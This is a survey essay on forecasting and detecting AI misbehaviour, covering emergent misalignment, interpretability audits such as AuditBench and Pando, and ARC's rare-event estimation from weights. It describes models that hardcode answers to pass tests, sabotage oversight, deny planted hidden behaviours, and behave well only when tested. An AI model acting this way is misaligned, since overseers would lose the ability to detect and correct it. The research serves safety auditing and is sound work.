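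Most of these studies use data that researchers designed to be bad. Reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly, is a more realistic source of bad behaviour because it can arise in ordinary training. Anthropic reported in 2025 that broad misalignment followed reward hacking in realistic training. In OpenAI's experiments, models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned. Knowing that a model has learned to cheat is therefore not enough to predict how far the bad behaviour will spread.

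### Would the internal predictors have flagged an unknown effect?

Betley discovered emergent misalignment by asking a model questions, and other researchers built the internal predictors afterwards. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge how much this helped them. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, had prompts that brought it out, and had a grader that could recognise it easily. The fine-tuning was also brief, so little else had changed inside the model. Somebody about to fine-tune a model on insecure code in 2024 would not have known what to look for.

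The OpenAI team tested part of their method without the first of these advantages. They set aside the misalignment prompts and ranked features only by how much their activation had risen on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 of the 2.1 million. An analyst who read those 100 would probably have wondered why a coding model had an active feature for villains, and could have confirmed the problem by asking the model a few questions. However, the team did not know how well the steering step would work without the prompts.

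A more basic limitation is that this method needs a model that has already been through the training, and by then asking it some unrelated questions takes little effort. Reading features is most valuable where such questions fail to reveal misalignment, and there is some evidence that it can work there. The toxic persona feature was more active in a model that had learned reward hacking, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment tests and nobody had selected the feature with reward hacking in mind. A model with a trigger phrase would be harder to detect, because the feature might stay inactive until the trigger appears, and a comparison on ordinary prompts would then miss the misalignment too.

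Persona vectors don't need the fine-tuned model, but somebody has to choose the trait. I would not want to overstate this handicap.

A developer who routinely checked every data set against a list of bad traits that included "evil" might have flagged the insecure code without knowing that code could make a model evil. But the list would have to include the right trait, and few developers would think to check for traits such as a fondness for Ronald Reagan.

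Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that AI researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely predict before training how a model will behave. The main exception they give is forecasts of pretraining loss. They want researchers to study how behaviour develops during training so that they can predict it and intervene before a run ends. Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that misalignment appears late is an example of what such work can show.

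Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran the broadest test so far of predictions from training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 data sets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. A forecaster had to predict before training whether a given data set would significantly increase a given behaviour in a given model. Leading language models did badly when asked directly, with AUROC scores from 0.48 to 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5), although emergent misalignment had been discovered more than a year earlier.

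Chen and colleagues' own system did better, with an AUROC of 0.80. A language model reads samples of the training data and rates how strongly and broadly they push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often each behaviour has emerged in earlier runs and how often the target model already shows it. On a test set where half the cases were real increases, the system was correct about 70% of the time. The models and data sets were new to it, and it had no access to the target model's activations.

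However, the forecaster had seen the same 16 behaviours in earlier runs, and it relies almost entirely on the rating of how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues included that rating because of what researchers had learned from emergent misalignment. They suggest testing whether the forecaster can flag behaviours that were withheld while building it, but leave that experiment to future work.

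## Whether interpretability tools help to predict behaviour

Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that it should become a kind of brain scan that developers could use to find problems, such as a tendency to deceive, before releasing a model. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He expected the methods to remain too unreliable to settle whether a model was deceptive, and thought developers should use them as one of several defences.

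Researchers can test part of this dispute by asking someone to predict what a model will do, once with an interpretability tool and once without. The comparison is necessary because a careful reader can often predict much of a model's behaviour from its outputs alone, so a tool may find real structure inside the network without adding to what the reader already knew.

### Predicting the rule a model has learned

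In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules gave the right answer for every training string. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. The rules disagree on `())(`, for example, because it has two brackets of each kind but its third bracket closes nothing. The team left all strings on which the rules disagree out of training and used 1,000 of them as a test.

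Every model labelled at least 99% of the familiar strings correctly, but the models differed widely on the unfamiliar ones. Sixty-six followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 labelled the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this shortcut for the familiar strings, because it mislabels many of them. More testing on familiar strings would not have revealed these differences.

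The researchers looked for clues in the models' attention heads. An attention head is a component that assigns a weight to each position in the input and draws more information from positions with higher weights. In some models, a head's weights at the end of a string separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from the others. Applying the nesting rule requires this information, so the researchers guessed that models with such a head would follow the rule on unfamiliar strings.

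The guess was mostly right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule. However, only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head, so the rest could not be identified this way.

The team also measured how well the attention clue ranked models that learned the nesting rule above models that didn't, using AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. On held-out models, the clue scored 0.85, while a predictor that used only each model's depth, width and weight decay (a training setting that penalises large weights) scored 0.95. Looking inside the models was therefore unnecessary when results from similar models were already available. But for combinations of depth and weight decay that were new to the predictor, its score fell to 0.54, while the attention clue scored 0.73.

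A second experiment used 79 models that turned English statements into questions. For example, a model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb, which were always the same word in training. An attention head that concentrated on the main clause's auxiliary predicted which rule a model would follow where the two verbs differed, with an AUROC of 0.76.

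### A clue that is not a cause

Interpretability researchers usually check an explanation by ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring what changes. Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket models to weight all earlier positions equally. If the heads were carrying out the nesting rule, the models should have followed it less.

This happened in models whose heads always put more weight on the offending positions. Other heads switched which positions they weighted more depending on how the string ended, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule more often after ablation. The switching heads were good evidence that a model had learned the rule, even though they interfered with following it. Li and colleagues suspect that these heads are a by-product of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

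In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads made almost no difference to their behaviour. An internal feature can therefore be used to predict behaviour it doesn't cause, as long as the two tend to occur together across many models.

The bracket experiment also shows how the choice of test inputs can mislead someone who relies on ablation. On familiar strings, ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested only those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered, but they mattered a great deal on unfamiliar strings.

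The main limitation is that the researchers needed a large population of models to establish the correlation. A company with one new chatbot doesn't have 270 related models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is already known. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that individual heads may have less distinct roles in larger models.

### Predicting which answers will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) needed only one model at a time in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, and predicted whether it would answer a question correctly after the style of question had changed.

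In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A sensible algorithm compares the price with each bound and answers yes only if the price passes both comparisons. Researchers look for where the model stores an intermediate result, such as the outcome of one comparison, by copying part of its activations from one question into a run on another. If the answer changes as the algorithm implies, that part probably stores the result.

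Huang and colleagues used these stored results to make predictions in two ways. The more accurate one, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Find where the model stores the intermediate result, using familiar questions.
2. Run the model on a new question and record the stored result.
3. Insert that result into runs on several familiar questions that the model answered correctly.
4. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the inserted result implies. The more often it does, the more likely the answer to the new question is to be correct.

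The reasoning is that a model that handles a new question in its usual way should compute an intermediate result that also works in other runs. If the result doesn't work there, the model has probably handled the question differently, and there is less reason to trust its answer.

The other method, value probing, takes less compute because it avoids the repeated runs. Researchers train a simple classifier to read the intermediate result from the model's activations on familiar questions. When the classifier has low confidence in the result for a new question, they predict that the model will answer incorrectly.

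The team compared both methods with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer, and with an ordinary probe. They trained the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last word of the question, whether or not these played any part in the answer. The table gives AUROC scores for some of the changed questions. Where a method had several versions, the table uses the best one.

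| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Working out whom a sentence refers to, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
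| Following an instruction, rephrased prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings tested. Its advantage was less consistent on familiar questions. On price comparisons, for example, the ordinary probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91, but the probe's score fell to 0.63 when the currency changed.

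Huang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that something can help predict a model's behaviour without causing it, probably because the two teams were predicting different things. Li and colleagues compared models, and a by-product of learning a rule can distinguish the models that learned it from those that didn't. Huang and colleagues compared one model's answers to different questions. An activation that merely accompanies right answers on familiar questions may no longer do so when the questions change, whereas one that helps produce the answer is more likely to remain informative.

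Counterfactual simulation depends on knowing roughly how the model solves the task. The multiple-choice exam covered subjects from law to algebra, and the researchers knew little about how the model answered the questions. On familiar questions from that exam, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79 and confidence scored 0.81. Nobody has a comparable understanding of how models flatter users or sabotage tasks, which are the kinds of behaviour a pre-release examination would need to find.

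### When asking the model is enough

A test of an interpretability tool can credit the tool with information that the model would have given in ordinary conversation, unless the test controls for this. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. For example, an examiner might use a tool to discover that a model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode, but the model might have said so if asked.

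Zhong and colleagues state the point mathematically. Let I be the amount of information that a tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the examiner already has from the new input, earlier examples and the model's own explanation. Then, for an examiner who makes the best possible use of everything available:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

The quantity I is called conditional mutual information. If the tool only repeats information the examiner already has, both I and the gain are zero. If I is 0.005, the gain can be at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. For comparison, learning the result of a fair coin toss gives about 0.69 in the same units. Real examiners don't use their information perfectly, so a tool could still help them by presenting known facts more clearly.

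To separate the two sources of information, the team fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each copy learned a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. The inputs had ten fields, such as brand, price and mileage, and the rule depended on one to four of them. A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give confident but false explanations that cited irrelevant fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

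An examiner then saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, sometimes with extra information about the same ten inputs. The examiner was itself a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 guessed the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess to 90 further inputs. These are the percentages of decisions it predicted correctly:

| Extra information | Untrained explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
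|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models to explain themselves helped prediction more than any interpretability tool when the explanations were truthful, but made predictions slightly worse when they were false. Both gradient-based methods did better than giving the examiner no extra information in all three conditions, but they beat asking only when the explanations were untrained or false. In those two conditions they gained about 3 to 5 points.

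A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this idea. Circuit tracing is meant to map the chain of internal features that leads to an output. The logit lens translates a network's intermediate activations into words. The team examined what explained the variation in the scores that several tools gave to each field. For relevance patching, more than half of the variation depended on whether the field was part of the hidden rule. For the logit lens, this accounted for about 2%, while almost half depended on which field it was. The logit lens could show that the model had represented the car's brand, but not whether the brand affected the decision.

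Even the gains from relevance patching were modest. When the rules used four fields, every method predicted only 57% to 61% of decisions correctly, compared with about half for guessing. The gains grew to about 10 points when the examiner had three examples instead of ten. The team also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to build a better examiner. The agent tested 78 versions and improved on relevance patching by one or two points.

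Zhong and colleagues describe their setting as easier than a real audit because the fields have labels and the rules are simple. I think this is mostly fair, though a model trained on one artificial rule may store it in a way that suits some tools better than others.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Real examiners don't usually know which behaviour to predict. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the examiner has to find it first. The team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the one in Pando, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user. Others favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, or passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. The team also trained each version not to admit to its behaviour when questioned.

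The examiner was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. In every condition it could chat with the model, and in most it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. Three black-box tools did much better. In each case, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for a particular way of getting text out of the target:

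- Text completion gives the target a piece of raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. It raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The rate was 53.2%.
- Prefilling writes the beginning of the target's reply and lets it carry on from there. The rate was 51.6%.

No white-box tool did as well. One, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. It often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

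User sampling was especially useful for models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When these models wrote messages as if they were users, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 investigations of the models with weaker training against admitting it. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

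Part of the black-box advantage came from the second language model. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, often because the agent didn't use them. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the investigations where it was available. The comparison therefore shows which complete tools worked best with this agent, and a more capable agent might get more from the white-box tools.

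Sheshadri and colleagues found several cases where the agent had good evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. For the models that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for cheating.

How the team had trained a behaviour also made a large difference. Some models had learned it from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. For document-trained models with the weaker training against admitting the behaviour, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Under the stronger training, which explicitly penalised admissions, white-box tools made results slightly worse on average for both kinds of model. On the hardest models to audit, which were trained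 on conversations and given the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

A sparse autoencoder helped the agent find a hidden hostility to AI regulation. On one model with this trait, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 investigations with the autoencoder, up from 1 of 16 without it. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 when it used text completion, and in 15 of 16 when it used prefilling.

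### Predicting the effect of an edit

Researchers planted the behaviours in both of these benchmarks. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that arose by themselves. The paper's system, CHIVE, runs a model on many prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and picks out surprising responses. An AI agent then edits the prompts to find out what causes those responses.

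In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. It actually returns numbers from 2 to 11, because the code adds the second parameter to a random number from 0 to 9. The model made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the names apparently caused it.

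Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction test. A second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. Of the 1,294 edits for Gemma, half had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and half by no more than 15, although the agent had proposed those as promising too.

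Sometimes Opus could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in ordinary sentences). None of them helped, as AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings the team tried on Gemma, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The result was similar for a second target model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

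Each of these researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had good reason to hope for a better result. They also checked that Opus was using the tools' output, and found that it changed its predictions in response. But the improvements were offset by cases where the output was misleading or left out important information.

The tools' outputs generally described the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, without stating that one caused the other. For the renamed parameters, a useful output would have stated that the names were causing the error. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

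Some interpretability researchers say that the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. These results weaken this defence of the tools, though four cases are too few to show that the tools never produce a surprising idea.

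Training on the results of earlier edits was more effective. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Their AUROC scores on new cases came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. The models' predictions don't seem to depend on special access to their own internals. When the team trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on each other's results, each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own.

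### Why the results differ

The positive results come from settings where the researchers already knew what to look for inside the network. Li and colleagues knew the two rules a model might have learned, and Huang and colleagues started from algorithms that earlier research had worked out. The examiners in AuditBench had to discover the behaviour, and those in CHIVE had to judge a proposed cause without knowing how the model worked.

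Model size probably matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the tools that failed in Pando were tested on a model with only 2 billion parameters, while counterfactual simulation worked on one with 8 billion.

The kind of information a tool provides seems more important. Gradients and counterfactual simulation both measure how something affects the output. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens mainly describe what a network's activations contain, which includes many things that have no effect on the behaviour in question. A description can still be useful if it correlates with behaviour, as the attention patterns did across Li and colleagues' models, but somebody has to establish the correlation first.

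In CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them, because changing them comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to forecast. This was reasonable for a test of prediction, but it excluded methods that intervene, such as counterfactual simulation, so CHIVE doesn't show whether they would have helped.

Planted behaviours can also make white-box tools look better than they are. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves obvious traces in a model's activations. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, for example, an examiner can look for a concept that is active even though the conversation never mentions it. In natural cases the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the parameter names, and anyone who reads the conversation can see it. The persona features that OpenAI found in models fine-tuned on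 bad advice belong with the planted cases, because the researchers caused the change themselves.

CHIVE is biased in the opposite direction. It includes only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses and that a change to the prompt can largely switch on or off. Someone reading the conversation has a good chance of guessing the causes of such behaviours without interpretability tools. The results provide little evidence about rare behaviours, or about causes that leave no trace in the text.

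### Behaviour that no test shows

Defenders of interpretability can reply that these contests leave out the case they care about most, a model that behaves well in every test and badly in use. Researchers score predictions against what a model does when they run it, so they could not score a prediction that this model would behave badly in use. Black-box methods would also fail on it, however well they did in AuditBench, because its test outputs would contain no evidence of the problem.

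Karvonen and colleagues agree that interpretability tools matter most for questions whose answers no other method can check, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic already uses the tools for such questions on the models it releases. But Karvonen and colleagues argue that researchers should also test the tools on questions with known answers, because a tool that fails on these is less likely to work on harder ones.

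Some benchmarks come closer to the difficult case than others. Pando's models gave false explanations, and the gradient methods kept a small advantage over asking questions. AuditBench's models denied their behaviour but still showed it in the right circumstances, so a varied enough set of prompts could expose it. Neither benchmark contained a model that recognised tests and behaved well only during them.

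The reply is correct about what the contests cover, but it provides no evidence that the tools would succeed beyond that. Someone who relies on a clean result needs to know how often the examination misses a flaw. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw and the examination never raises a false alarm. If it finds 51% of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 5%. If it finds 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%.

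These two detection rates are averages across tools for the easiest and hardest types of model in AuditBench. The models had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the team had trained them. Nobody yet knows which rate is closer to the one for a model that acquired a flaw by accident during ordinary training, or whether that rate would be lower than both. Amodei was describing what interpretability might become, so results from 2026 can't refute him, but they give developers little reason to treat an examination that finds no flaws as more than one piece of evidence among several.

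## Estimating behaviour from the weights without running the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants an algorithm that takes a network's weights and returns the probability that the network will do something catastrophic on a stated distribution of inputs. Unlike most interpretability researchers, ARC doesn't require explanations that people can read. It compares its mechanistic estimate with the one a developer would get by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of compute. In 2026 its researchers beat random sampling on some networks with random weights, but they can't yet do this for trained networks.

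### Why sampling fails for rare events

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* starts with a catastrophe detector, a program that labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average label over a distribution of inputs is the probability of a catastrophic output. A developer who could calculate this average with little compute could train the model to lower it.

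Random sampling estimates the average badly when catastrophes are rare. If the true probability p is small, the typical error after N runs is about √(p/N). Dividing by p gives the error as a share of the true value:

relative error ≈ 1/√(pN)

If an event has a probability of one in a million, estimating that probability from 100 million runs gives a typical error of 10%. With one million runs, the typical error is 100%, no better than guessing zero. A developer therefore learns little from N runs about probabilities below 1/N.

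ARC illustrates the alternative with a detector that outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold. Suppose an analyst can work out from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, and each holds with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then

10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18

The analyst needs roughly a million samples for each condition, or 3 million in all. Plain sampling would need about 10^18.

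The smaller sample is enough only if the conditions are independent. Suppose instead that the other two both held in one of every 1,000 cases where the first did. The true probability would be 10^-9, a billion times the estimate, and 3 million samples would almost certainly contain no example of all three together. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the structure of the network.

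### Rare outputs in small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular next token when given random text of some kind, such as Spanish words or Python code. They used trained Transformers with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They had measured these probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text, whereas each method could use at most 65,536 runs.

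Importance sampling worked best. It searches for inputs that are likely to produce the token, runs the model on them more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for the difference. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the search as in the original distribution, each time it produces the token counts as a thousandth of an occurrence.

The main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, takes the activations just before the model's output, splits each set into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the token. With 65,536 samples, there would be about 4.3 billion combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent, although they are only known to be uncorrelated. It did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

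Wu and Hilton were still more interested in methods of the second kind, because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of one in 2^256 for the code's probability.

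Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in how Wu and Hilton's earlier study had scored the methods. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Someone assessing a real model could not make this adjustment because they wouldn't know the true probabilities.

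Parulekar and Liu used a score that accepts zeros, and added their own method, which approaches a rare event in stages. For example, an event with a one-in-a-billion probability can be split into nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. Their method was less biased than the older Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which overestimated the rarest probabilities. But when the score penalised underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition scored better because it erred on the high side. A safety assessor might reasonably prefer it, since an overestimate causes a false alarm while an underestimate could let a dangerous model through.

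All of these methods still run the model many times, and they estimate only the probability of a single token. As Wu and Hilton point out, a developer worried about one token could block it. The harms people worry about usually involve long answers or sequences of actions. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the research, the team has since moved to simpler networks and a more theoretical question.

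### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that deduction from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

Let M be a network with weights θ, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of its output over random inputs. If a developer averages N runs, the expected squared error is σ²/N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², where ε sets the error the developer will tolerate. In its first version, the principle holds that every type of network has an estimator G, and every set of weights has an explanation π, such that G meets three requirements:

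1. Run time: G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Accuracy: (G(θ, π, ε) − μ)² ≤ ε²σ².
3. Deduction: G works out its estimate from the structure of the network, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

The last requirement makes the estimator mechanistic. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of zero. Somebody then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the 100 known outputs but keep its original estimate of zero for the other million or so inputs, so its overall estimate would be about 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimator may change its answer once it has that explanation.

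This caution is meant for models that behave well only when they recognise a test. But the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, acknowledges that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Without one, nobody can fully prove or refute the principle.

The explanation π may be about as long as the list of weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects trained networks to contain mathematical structures too complex for anyone to understand in full, so a complete explanation might be as unreadable as the network. ARC's purpose doesn't require people to understand the explanation, because an algorithm will process it.

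However, with so much room, the explanation could simply contain the value of μ, and the estimator could copy it out. This would meet the accuracy requirement without any understanding of the network, so the first version of the principle fails.

ARC's repair is to split the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must now estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen context, and its accuracy counts on average over contexts:

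E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² E_c[σ²(c)]

Here E_c is the average over contexts, and μ(c) and σ²(c) are the mean and variance of the output in context c. A context of 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values, so the explanation can't list an answer for each one and has to contain something more general about how the network works.

Even if the principle is true, an estimator that was only as accurate as sampling would be of little use for estimating the probability of catastrophes. For a probability of 10^-18 and a budget of a million runs, the accuracy requirement allows a typical error of about 10^-12, a million times the probability itself. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better on trained ones, because they have a lot of structure it can exploit. It does not expect to beat sampling everywhere. For example, if a network's output depends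 on 1,024 effectively random cases, there is no faster method than checking them.

For an explanation to be useful, there must also be a way to find it. ARC proposes building it during training, with a second algorithm that records structure as it forms in the weights. If this algorithm took as much computation as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

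### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's most developed estimator is for multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest types of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies an activation function to every result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The width n is the number of neurons in each layer.

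Cumulant propagation follows a summary of all the inputs through the network, rather than each input individually. The summary consists of cumulants, which are statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian (a bell curve), and they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

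The version that tracks means and covariances goes through the network as follows:

1. Start with the input distribution. ARC uses independent Gaussian inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Multiply by the weights. If the means are μ and the covariance matrix is Σ, they become Wμ and WΣWᵀ, where W is the weight matrix. This step is exact.
3. Apply the activation function. Treat each neuron's value as Gaussian and calculate its new mean and variance with a formula. For ReLU, approximate the new covariance of two neurons by multiplying the old one by each neuron's probability of being positive.
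4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then multiply by the final weights and read off the mean of the output.

Suppose a neuron in the first layer has weights of 3 and 4 on two inputs. Its value before ReLU has mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. Its mean after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This calculation requires no samples and is exact for this neuron.

Errors appear in later layers because the values after ReLU are no longer Gaussian. The neuron in the example outputs exactly zero half the time. But each neuron in the next layer adds up many such values, and sums of many weakly related values are close to Gaussian, so the Gaussian approximation is more accurate in wider networks. Tracking higher-order cumulants corrects much of the remaining error.

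### What it achieves on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) extends this method to cumulants of any order. The estimates are for a specific network with randomly drawn weights, as networks have before training. When the method tracks cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the network's width.

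Each run of a network of width n takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². The team proved that its best algorithm needs time proportional to only n/ε², a factor of n faster. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and requires a target mean squared error no larger than about 1/n².

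The evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments, mainly at width 256. With four hidden layers, the algorithms sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold.

To test the algorithm on rare events, the team estimated the probability that an output neuron would exceed a high threshold. The algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 sampled runs of the network. For probabilities 100 times below 1/5,695, or about one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%. A developer who saw no such event in 5,695 runs could have used the 3/N rule to get an upper bound of only one in 1,900. But at probabilities nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695, the algorithm was hardly better than guessing zero.

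This result is substantial because it shows that researchers can use a network's weights to deduce fairly accurate probabilities for events that sampling with the same amount of compute would almost certainly miss. But the events were outputs of an untrained network, on inputs whose distribution the researchers knew exactly.

### Depth, speed and training

The method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper, whereas sampling does not. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when Wu and colleagues tracked fourth-order cumulants. They conjecture that its error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers.

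Using fewer operations also doesn't always save time. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the work, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its algorithms often take longer to run than sampling. Most of the running time goes on a small share of the operations, which the team wrote in unoptimised code. Better programming could probably fix much of this.

ARC has invited others to improve the algorithms through a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The organisers expect the best methods to avoid sampling, but the rules allow it, and some entrants have used it heavily. One entrant's *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* reports sampling through the first 31 layers of a 32-layer network and calculating only the last one analytically. Another's *Complementary Errors Beat Either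 Branch* (2026) describes a weighted average for networks of width 1,024 and depth 16, with three quarters of the weight on a form of covariance propagation and one quarter on sampling. These are the entrants' own accounts, but they suggest that sampling remains useful in deep networks, even to people trying to outperform it.

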